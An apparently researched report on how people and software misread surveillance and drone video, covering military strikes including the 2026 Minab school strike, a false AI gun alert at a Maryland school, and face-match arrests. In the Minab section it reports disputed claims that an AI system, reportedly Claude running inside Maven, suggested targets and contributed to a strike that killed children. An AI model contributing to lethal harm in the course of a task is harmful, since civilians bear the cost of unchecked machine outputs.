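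Supporters also argue that better detection would prevent deaths. Maven was not involved in a 2021 US strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and one member of the Maven team claimed that AI on drone feeds would have saved them. The military could test this by running its detectors on the recorded video, as it did with the shepherd, but the test would not show whether the people in charge would have believed a warning.

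Critics worry that commanders will use the time saved to strike more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military deploys these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House warned that human approval could become a formality because of automation bias. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm several times in quick succession.

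That quotation is the most direct published evidence of hasty review, but it comes from one officer. Quick approval may be reasonable if the screen shows a row of obvious tanks, but dangerous if it shows ordinary trucks. CSIS, by contrast, says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. It bases this on the system's design, which lets people check the labels, but gives no data on how well they check them.

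Critics also cite Somalia, where the monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and the rest to more deaths per strike.

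These figures don't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, the US government loosened its rules for strikes in part of Somalia and let lower-ranking commanders approve them. The first troops to receive the software disconnected it, so it was probably not in use for the whole later period. The figures do support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

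### What the Pentagon has not published

For years, journalists have been unable to obtain records about Maven through freedom of information requests, and its budget is classified. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes involved AI. It has not published current false alarm or detection rates for drone video, how long reviewers spend on each target or how often they overrule the system.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the system would mean little on its own. If they rejected only 2% of its recommendations, the software might be very accurate, or the reviewers might be accepting recommendations without checking them carefully. To find out which, the military would have to check a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations against later evidence.

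The platform may already hold part of the data, because it lets users confirm or correct labels and can store assessments of strike damage. But an image of a destroyed building shows only that the weapon hit it. Finding out whether it was the right building may require reports from the ground.

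## Case reports from military strikes: who misread what

The US military sometimes gathers reports from the ground, usually after a strike has killed civilians. Investigators can then compare what people believed before the strike with what was there. The four cases below span nearly 40 years. In Uruzgan and Kabul, people misread drone video without any AI involved. In the Persian Gulf, a warship's crew misreported what their computers displayed. In Minab, planners relied on an old record of a building that had become a school. The Minab strike did not depend on drone video, but it shows how old data can pass through a fast targeting system without anyone examining it.

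| | Uruzgan, 2010 | Kabul, 2021 | Flight 655, 1988 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sensors recorded | Three vehicles and their passengers | A white car, its driver and the people he met | A climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code | A fenced-off building with a playground |
| Who interpreted it | Drone crew and video analysts | A team directing drones | The crew of a warship | Intelligence analysts and target planners |
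| What they believed | Taliban fighters were preparing an attack | The car carried a bomb | A fighter jet was attacking | The building belonged to a naval base |
| Contrary signs | Children, and a convoy driving away | A child near the car | The climb, the code and an officer's suggestion | Painted walls, a website and an analyst's note |
| Role of AI | None | None known | None, though computers tracked the aircraft | Disputed |

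### Uruzgan: three hours of watching

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US aircraft crew noticed vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, that seemed to be signalling to each other with their headlights. US special forces were on the ground a few miles away, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the convoy for more than three hours, while video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The passengers were civilians, and between 15 and 23 of them died, depending on the count.

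The official investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, and the transcript of the drone crew's conversation show how the first belief affected later readings. When the convoy stopped and the men got out to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. But most Afghan travellers would stop to pray at dawn, so the observation had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely have changed the odds that the men were Taliban.

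The convoy later turned away from the special forces. The Americans interpreted this as an attempt to get around them. If driving towards the troops and driving away from them would both be read as signs of an attack, the direction of travel isn't evidence of an attack.

The screeners reported seeing children. The drone crew objected that children would not be out at that hour and complained that the screeners were quicker to report a child than a rifle. The crew first told the special forces about two possible children, then described them as adolescents or teenagers, and finally mentioned only one adolescent. Someone on the ground replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous, although nobody had established that the boy had one. The crew also reported no women, but several were in the vehicles.

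The ground commander relied on these radio reports. McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts that should have given the commander a better analysis. The screeners' first reading was more accurate than the version that reached the commander. Better detection alone would not have fixed the problem, because a machine's label of "child" could also have been distorted before it reached him.

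### Kabul: a description that fitted too many cars

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that another attack was coming and might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one with up to six drones for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

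White Corollas are very common in Kabul. If the city had 200,000 cars and one in 20 was a white Corolla, the description would have fitted 10,000 cars. The car had also visited a building that the military associated with Islamic State, but this narrowed the choice only if the military was right about the building. From then on, ordinary events looked suspicious. The team saw someone hand over a computer bag, the kind of bag the airport bomber was thought to have used. A *New York Times* investigation in September 2021 found that containers Ahmadi had loaded into the car held water.

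Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief) and communication failures. The recorded video showed a child at the site two minutes before the missile launch, but nobody on the team noticed. Said stressed that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. People who review the recording after the deaths know to look, so they see more than a careful person would have seen at the time.

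Even after the strike, officials said that a large secondary blast showed the car had contained explosives. They later concluded that the blast had probably come from a gas tank. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month, as the news agency AP notes in an article comparing that response with the one after Minab.

Said recommended giving someone in the room the job of arguing against the team's interpretation. This might also have helped in Uruzgan, but the challenger, like any second reviewer, would need to watch the footage before hearing what the team believed.

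Both cases also weaken the argument that people read video accurately if they have enough time. The watchers had hours and spent much of that time collecting observations that seemed to fit what they already believed.

### Flight 655: what the computers displayed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked the Airbus from take-off, and the crew fired about seven minutes later, believing it was an F-14 fighter.

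In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, while crew members told the captain that it was descending and picking up speed. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its findings support only part of the common account, in which the machine was right and the crew rejected it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, for example, treat the case as bias against automation.

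Aegis never displayed the aircraft as an airliner. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force shared with airlines, so the crew followed their procedures and classed it as unknown and presumed hostile. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Operators read it from smaller displays, which gave a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. An operator in the middle of a battle had to compare readings taken at different times to notice that the aircraft was climbing.

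The transponder evidence was more misleading. A ship can send a radio signal to an aircraft and receive a coded reply. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The tapes contained only a Mode III code from the airliner, but one operator reported a Mode II code associated with F-14s. Fogarty's most likely explanation was that the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there, which the operator then attributed to the airliner.

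Fogarty concluded that after that report, a key officer unconsciously distorted information to fit the expected attack, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". A later theory attributes the false reports of a descent to a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and the old number had passed to another aircraft far away, so anyone who looked up the old number could have read the other aircraft's altitude.

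One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. So the captain was weighing one person's doubt against several confident reports, not overruling a machine. This makes Flight 655 a poor example of algorithm aversion. It is better evidence that a correct measurement may be of little use if the person deciding receives it second-hand.

Fogarty's findings imply that, even without AI, a display with "climbing" next to the aircraft's symbol would have shown the captain the most important contrary evidence.

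### Minab: an old record of a changed building

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. By October, Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, had identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths soon after the attack, and a local prosecutor later reported 156. An older tally in the Airwars record lists 152.

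The school building had once been part of an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016. Watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, play areas, and walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026), CNN found that an image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard.

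Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents how much the school had published about itself. An internet search could have explained anything ambiguous in the images, so no one needed to search on the ground.

Anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. According to the inquiry, officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which still listed the school as a military target. Several news organisations have reported the same basic account.

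### A correct reading in the wrong system

At least one person had read the images correctly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier but that the people developing targets did not know.

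The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder also reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The school had had its own entrances for at least three years by then, so if the date is right, the imagery should have shown a building separated from the base. Either nobody looked at it closely enough, or people trusted the database entry over the picture.

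In July, CNN reported that the databases contained warnings about targets whose intelligence was badly out of date. According to Xinhua's summary, both MIDB and MARS indicated that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform used to develop targets. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that sources told CNN senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

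Time pressure makes this account somewhat plausible. According to Xinhua, analysts short of time updated the most dangerous targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many lower-priority ones unchecked. That order makes sense for protecting US forces, but it doesn't explain why commanders then approved strikes on the unchecked targets, even though a fixed building would probably still have been there a day later.

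Other checks were weak or missing. Target vetting, a review of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths. A former official told AP that the cuts had stopped work on updating the list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, which was already known to be out of date. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that current and former officials, some of whom had worked on the abandoned programme, thought it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. Nobody can test that prediction for Minab, but a correct list of schools would have addressed this error directly.

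### The dispute over AI

Accounts of AI's role in the strike range from direct cause to no role at all. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in an incident database, states that a US military AI system, reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error. The entry is labeled as AI-generated. Investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, but officials told The New York Times they thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

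In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor), Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who build target lists. They said the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that Central Command had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it could have compared more images or searched the internet. This argument is much weaker than the officials' and insiders' account, since he cites no test of such a system on the Minab images.

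Bloomberg's investigation in September 2026 attributed a larger role to AI. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that officials involved in the unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Staff were using Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

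Erfan's headline goes further than these findings because it names only one of the three causes. The headline of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French article on the same investigation, also goes further than the findings, though the article's summary describes AI as a contributing factor.

The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts are compatible on the main point, since people could have created the bad record and others could then have relied on software to catch it. That reliance would be an error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If Maven had no function for catching stale records, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks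 the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

It is also unclear whether Maven suggested the target. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no published account establishes that the Minab site was one of them. The site may have entered the platform from the old list, with the software only helping to plan the attack.

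Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify failures it did not create. The campaign's pace supports this argument, since it left officers less time to check each target. But more time might not have caught the error, because staff had already reviewed the building several times in peacetime without correcting the entry. In 1999, long before Maven, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site, much as some Central Command staff reportedly assumed Maven would flag a problem.

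### What the Pentagon has withheld

The investigating officer, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command then restricted access to it, and that the DIA had not begun its usual in-depth review by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still had not released it.

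The government's public statements have not settled the matter either. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) noted in March that nobody had produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. Even if true, Cooper's statement doesn't explain why the database listed the school as a military building. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, but he later acknowledged that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible.

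The missing documents matter for judging the software as well as the commanders. They could show which images people opened, whether the warnings appeared on the screens of those who approved the strike, and what Maven displayed for this target. Without them, the claim that staff relied too much on AI rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished report.

### Where the correct information stopped

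In three of the four cases, someone had information that could have prevented the deaths. The screeners saw children, an officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, and an analyst recognised the school. The decision-maker in each case received a weaker version of this information or never received it. In Kabul, the child was visible on the video, but nobody on the team noticed in time.

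Passing on the original evidence might therefore help more than adding another layer of approval. A commander who receives a short clip and the screeners' own words can see when the screeners disagree with the crew. A target record could show the date of its newest image and any dissenting notes, including those from other databases. Neither measure requires AI, although software could help collect the evidence.

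These cases show that human judgement is not automatically a safe alternative. They can't show how often people misread footage, or whether machines do so less often, because there is no matching count of the convoys that people read correctly. They also reveal little about missed threats, because mistaking an attacker for a farmer would rarely lead to the same kind of inquiry.

It is hard to say what AI would have changed. A detector might have flagged the child in Kabul, but it could also have produced many false alarms over eight hours of video from several drones. In Uruzgan, the crew had already argued with people who reported children.

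For Minab, the military could test software by giving it the images and records available for all the first day's targets, including the correct ones, and counting both the errors it finds and its false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets had become civilian buildings, and the software flagged nine of them along with 5% of the rest. Reviewers would have about 59 flags to check. At half an hour each, that would take roughly 30 hours, which a small team could complete in a day.

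The test would not show whether commanders would have waited for the team to finish. They reportedly already had warnings that the data were old. A flag that this building now had a playground would have been much more specific than a warning about old data, and harder to dismiss as routine, but someone would still have had to stop the strike.

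## Police drones, camera alerts and face matches: use and documented errors

In October 2025, safety staff at a Maryland high school decided within two minutes that a camera alert was false. Police arrived 17 minutes later anyway and handcuffed a student who had been eating Doritos. As in Uruzgan, a correct reading of an image did not reach the people with guns. This was a fixed camera, but the same kinds of software can analyse drone video, and US police are rapidly getting permission to fly drones to emergency calls.

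### Drones sent ahead of officers

In a *drone as first responder* programme, a drone flies from a launch pad, often on the roof of a municipal building, to the scene of an emergency call. An operator at a desk watches the live video and can tell officers what to expect before they arrive. US rules normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight, so a police department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly one across a city.

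The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a list of these waivers. Its article, republished on Techdirt's *police drones* page, reports that over 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had received one by February 2026, after the government simplified the process in April 2025. The government had granted only 976 in the previous seven years, so the rate rose from about 12 a month to about 100. Adding the two figures would probably overstate the number of agencies, because some may have received waivers under both processes. Some agencies with waivers have not started a programme.

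Some departments already combine drones with other video. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, use 14 drones alongside a real-time intelligence centre, according to Police1's *'You're not going to outrun a drone'* (2026).

Police departments and manufacturers say drones help officers understand a scene before they reach it. Manufacturers have a financial interest in this claim, and Axon, which also makes the Taser, reports that its drone platform is among its fastest-growing businesses. Even independent measurements of drone arrival times would not show whether operators interpret scenes correctly. To find that out, a department would have to record what the operator told officers and compare it with what the officers found. Many cities already publish the path and purpose of each flight, so they would only need to add these two entries to each record.

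The type of call also affects how often a reading is wrong. Techdirt cites an analysis of the drone programme in Chula Vista, California, which found that drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. Guns are presumably much rarer at noise complaints than at reported shootings, so a larger share of operators' gun reports there will be false alarms.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to these programmes mainly because of the loss of privacy. Leaked video from San Francisco police drones showed how easily the drones could watch innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. More accurate software would not remove this objection, and might strengthen it by making the footage easier to search.

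### Which software runs on which camera

Police use several kinds of software on video, and each gives them a different kind of result.

| Function | Camera in the examples here | What the software produces |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flight | Drone | A flight to the scene, with one operator able to supervise several drones |
| Licence-plate reading | Drone or fixed camera | A plate number to compare with a list |
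| Weapon alert | Fixed school cameras | A picture of a possible gun |
| Search by typed description | Recorded video from any camera | A ranked list of clips or pictures |
| Face matching | Fixed security cameras | A ranked list of people with similar faces |

Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers, added plate reading to its drones in 2025. Techdirt notes that this takes very little extra software, because police can store, share and analyse drone footage like any other video. Weapon alerts and face matching could therefore move to drones, but their accuracy on fixed cameras would not reliably predict their accuracy from the air, because a drone may be much farther away and filming the top of someone's head. In the aerial tests described earlier, software for finding the same person again did much worse at 120 metres than at 15.

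Searching by typed description works much like re-identification, except that the user supplies words rather than a picture. An officer can type "man in a red jacket with a backpack" instead of watching a day of footage. As with re-identification, the search may still return a top result even if the man never passed the camera.

A search can also be completely accurate and still return the wrong person. Suppose 5,000 people walk past a set of cameras in a day, and 50 of them are men with red jackets and backpacks. A perfect search finds all 50, at least 49 of whom are not the suspect. The US team in Kabul had this problem with white Corollas. Such a search can save much viewing time, but the officer still needs other evidence to choose among the results.

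### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert, to look for guns in their security camera video. The district counts more than 7,000 cameras, and a state report counts 9,500. When the program finds a possible gun, Omnilert's staff review the picture and may forward it to the district. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information.

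On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department school safety specialist reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
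| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket by the time officers pointed guns at him, according to Griffin (2025) in The Baltimore Banner. They handcuffed and searched him, and found only the bag. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the lawsuit that Allen and his friends filed in November 2026. They say eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and that the police handcuffed all four of them.

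People had reviewed the picture twice before the principal called anyone. Omnilert's staff got it wrong, and a company spokesperson told Griffin that they had "verified and forwarded" the image because it closely resembled a gun. The district's reviewers reached the correct conclusion in about two minutes, so more accurate reviewers there would not have prevented the police response.

### How the cancellation got lost

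Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published the findings of its investigation in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal received the alert by text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

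So the principal did try to check before the incident was over, but looking more closely at the picture could hide the most important message. It also added little independent evidence, because the same image had already misled the software and Omnilert's reviewers.

The alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department. One of the three people who cancelled it also worked with the police department, so the police had someone who knew the alert was false, but the officers who drove to the school did not know. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another of the inspector general's findings, that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. If the district cancels an alert after that, someone has to make sure the officers on their way know.

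The wording had also changed by the time it reached the officers. They were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", which left out that the alarm came from software and was uncertain. From that description, an officer can't tell whether a witness saw a gun or a program flagged a few pixels. The log entry "armed man approaching the road" in the first section of this reference has the same weakness.

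After the search, officers looked at the picture, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. They had already found the bag, which may have influenced their judgment. Omnilert's spokesperson maintained that most people would still think it looked like a gun. The district could test this by mixing the picture with others and showing them to people who have never heard of the case.

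It is also unclear whether the principal broke the rules. A district spokesperson told Griffin soon afterwards that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. A week later the district said principals received alerts only for awareness and should contact its safety office with any concerns. Both statements could be true if staff had learned the procedure in different ways. The inspector general could not confirm that principals had received the training the district described, because the district had no attendance records.

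### What "operated as designed" covers

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Omnilert told CBS, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that the system had detected a possible threat and sent it for human review, and that the company's involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved. The district's superintendent similarly argued that the program was supposed to raise an alert so that people could look, and that they did.

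This is a fair description of the detector. A program meant to catch guns before anyone fires has to allow some false alarms, and it can because a person checks its alerts afterward.

That defence is much weaker when applied to the whole system. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* page says the company always keeps a person in the loop to verify a detection and ensure a proper response. The system failed by that description, because the reviewers verified a bag as a gun and the response was not proper. The inspector general also found that the way alerts appeared on a phone could contribute to such a mistake.

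Critics reject the narrower definition. Branch (2025), in *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*, argues that if pointing guns at a child with a snack counts as success, the system itself is in question. The students' lawyers, in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, blame Omnilert's reviewers, the school officials and the police. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points". The timeline supports these broader accounts, since at least two failures had to occur before officers arrived. Omnilert forwarded a false alert, and someone acted on it after the district had cancelled it.

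Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software analyzes objects, not race or gender. But a program that doesn't analyze race can still produce more false alarms for one group, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

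### How often the alerts are wrong

The inspector general's figures are more useful than a vendor's accuracy claim because they come from two years of actual use. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required telling the police. If both rates apply to the same alerts, 10,000 flags would produce 400 forwarded alerts, and fewer than four of those would require telling the police.

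The students' claim in their lawsuit that this is a false positive rate of more than 99% is overstated. Some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look, so the software may have identified the shape correctly even though nobody needed to call the police. Still, the figures show that an unvalidated alert is very weak grounds for an armed response.

The lawsuit also says that the software gave Allen's picture a 90% probability of showing a gun. If so, that is another reason to treat such scores with caution. So few forwarded alerts needed the police that a 90% score seems unlikely to be well calibrated, unless most of those alerts had much lower scores or showed replicas.

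It is less clear what the program reacted to. Investigators concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, rather than the blue bag alone. He was holding something near his hip that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson also pointed to the lighting and the bag's colour, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025). These explanations are compatible, and both suggest that phones, wallets and other everyday objects could cause the same error.

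A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that officers moved students and searched the building but found no weapon. The police concluded that there had been no threat, though the search alone didn't prove the alert false, since someone could have left with a weapon.

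None of these figures measures how many guns the software misses. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes a small test in which a school district had officers display weapons in front of its cameras. One camera produced no detections. The tester thought it understandable that the camera missed a distant rifle, but not that it missed a weapon another officer held up well within the advertised range. Results from one camera on one morning aren't enough to estimate a detection rate, and the software has probably changed since.

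In January 2025, a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting. No court has established this. If the allegation is true, making the software less sensitive to prevent another false alert like Kenwood's could make another miss like this more likely.

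Changing who receives the alerts avoids that trade-off. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, only the security team sees them. The district's safety director told Griffin that it had no false positives. But he also described contacting parents after the system flagged children with toy weapons, so he may have been counting only unnecessary police responses. Sending alerts to fewer people makes it less likely that someone will miss a cancellation, but it also leaves fewer people to notice if the security team misses a real gun.

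The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This proposal addresses the Kenwood failure most directly, because it would have worked even if the principal had never seen the message, as long as the dispatcher could connect the call to the alert.

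### Arrests after face matches

Face matching uses software to identify a person, which nobody did with Allen at Kenwood. Its errors can put an innocent person in jail for much longer than Allen was detained. Police take a still from surveillance video, and the software compares the face in it with photographs such as mug shots or driving licences, then returns a ranked list of similar faces. An investigator picks a candidate from the list and is supposed to treat the match only as a lead.

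In January 2025 a *Washington Post* investigation found that police in the United States had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after a face match. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people identified this way without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Basic checks, such as looking into alibis or comparing fingerprints, would probably have cleared most of the eight before their arrest.

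Eight is a minimum, and more cases have become public since. Police do not always tell defendants about a face search, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail may never find out how police identified them. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of correct arrests that followed them.

In February 2025, a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that the police had run a face search on a grainy still from security video. The search returned several possible matches, and an investigator selected Trevis Williams. The police then put his photograph in a line-up, and the woman identified him.

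She had described a man about five feet six inches tall. Williams was six feet two and much heavier. Location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time. The police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. The department had treated the line-up as confirmation of the match and arrested Williams without resolving the difference in height or establishing where he had been at the time.

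### How a match contaminates its own confirmation

A line-up held after a face match may not provide separate evidence, even though the software compares photographs and the witness compares a photograph with a memory. The software has already searched a huge collection for someone who looks like the person in the video. If it picks an innocent person, that person is likely to resemble the culprit, and the witness may make the same mistake for the same reason.

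Suppose a witness has a 70% chance of picking the real culprit from a line-up and a 5% chance of picking an innocent suspect whom the police chose for reasons unrelated to appearance. The witness is then 14 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If a face search found the innocent suspect because of a resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick that person 50% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.4. If the other evidence gives a one in ten chance of guilt, the witness's choice raises it to 61% in the first case but only 13% in the second, although the witness sounds equally certain in both.

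Detroit police had even weaker confirmation when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. They had run a face search on a still from security video of a man stealing watches, and it returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. They then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She picked Williams, but her choice was a second comparison with the same footage, not an eyewitness identification. Police held him for about 30 hours.

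Telling a witness that the computer has found a match makes the problem worse, because the witness then has a reason other than memory to choose that face. Even a hint from the officer may have this effect. The effect can also last, because a witness who has studied a suspect's photograph may later recognise the person in court from the photograph rather than from the crime.

Officers can make a similar mistake when they compare the still with the suggested face. In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, wrong guidance led people to misjudge faces they were looking at, whether they thought the guidance came from an AI or from humans. An officer who expects a match may notice a similar beard and explain away a different ear, or decide that the witness was wrong about the height.

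If the person running a line-up doesn't know which photograph is the suspect's, they can't give the witness hints, but the suspect still looks like the culprit. Police therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on facial resemblance, such as fingerprints, phone records or a receipt. Before the line-up in Trevis Williams's case, they already had evidence of an eight-inch height difference between him and the culprit. The software had compared only faces, so the height difference was independent of the match, and it suggested that the culprit was someone else.

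## How courts and official rules treat a machine's reading of video

Rules of evidence apply to what a party offers in court, so they often don't cover a machine reading that police used only as a lead. If Trevis Williams had gone to trial, for example, prosecutors could have relied on the witness who picked him from the line-up without mentioning the face search that led police to include him. When a party does offer a machine reading, the requirements depend on the kind of exhibit.

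| Exhibit | What the party offering it must show in a US federal court | What the other side can test |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine | The camera, the file's history and the person who recorded it |
| Enhanced version | That it accurately reproduces or fairly represents the original, using a reliable method | The processing, if they can repeat it |
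| Machine's label or match | That the method is reliable, if an expert presents it; otherwise the standard is unclear | Error rates, and the software's results on other footage |
| Machine-written account | Unclear, if a witness simply repeats it | The account against the footage |

### Original footage

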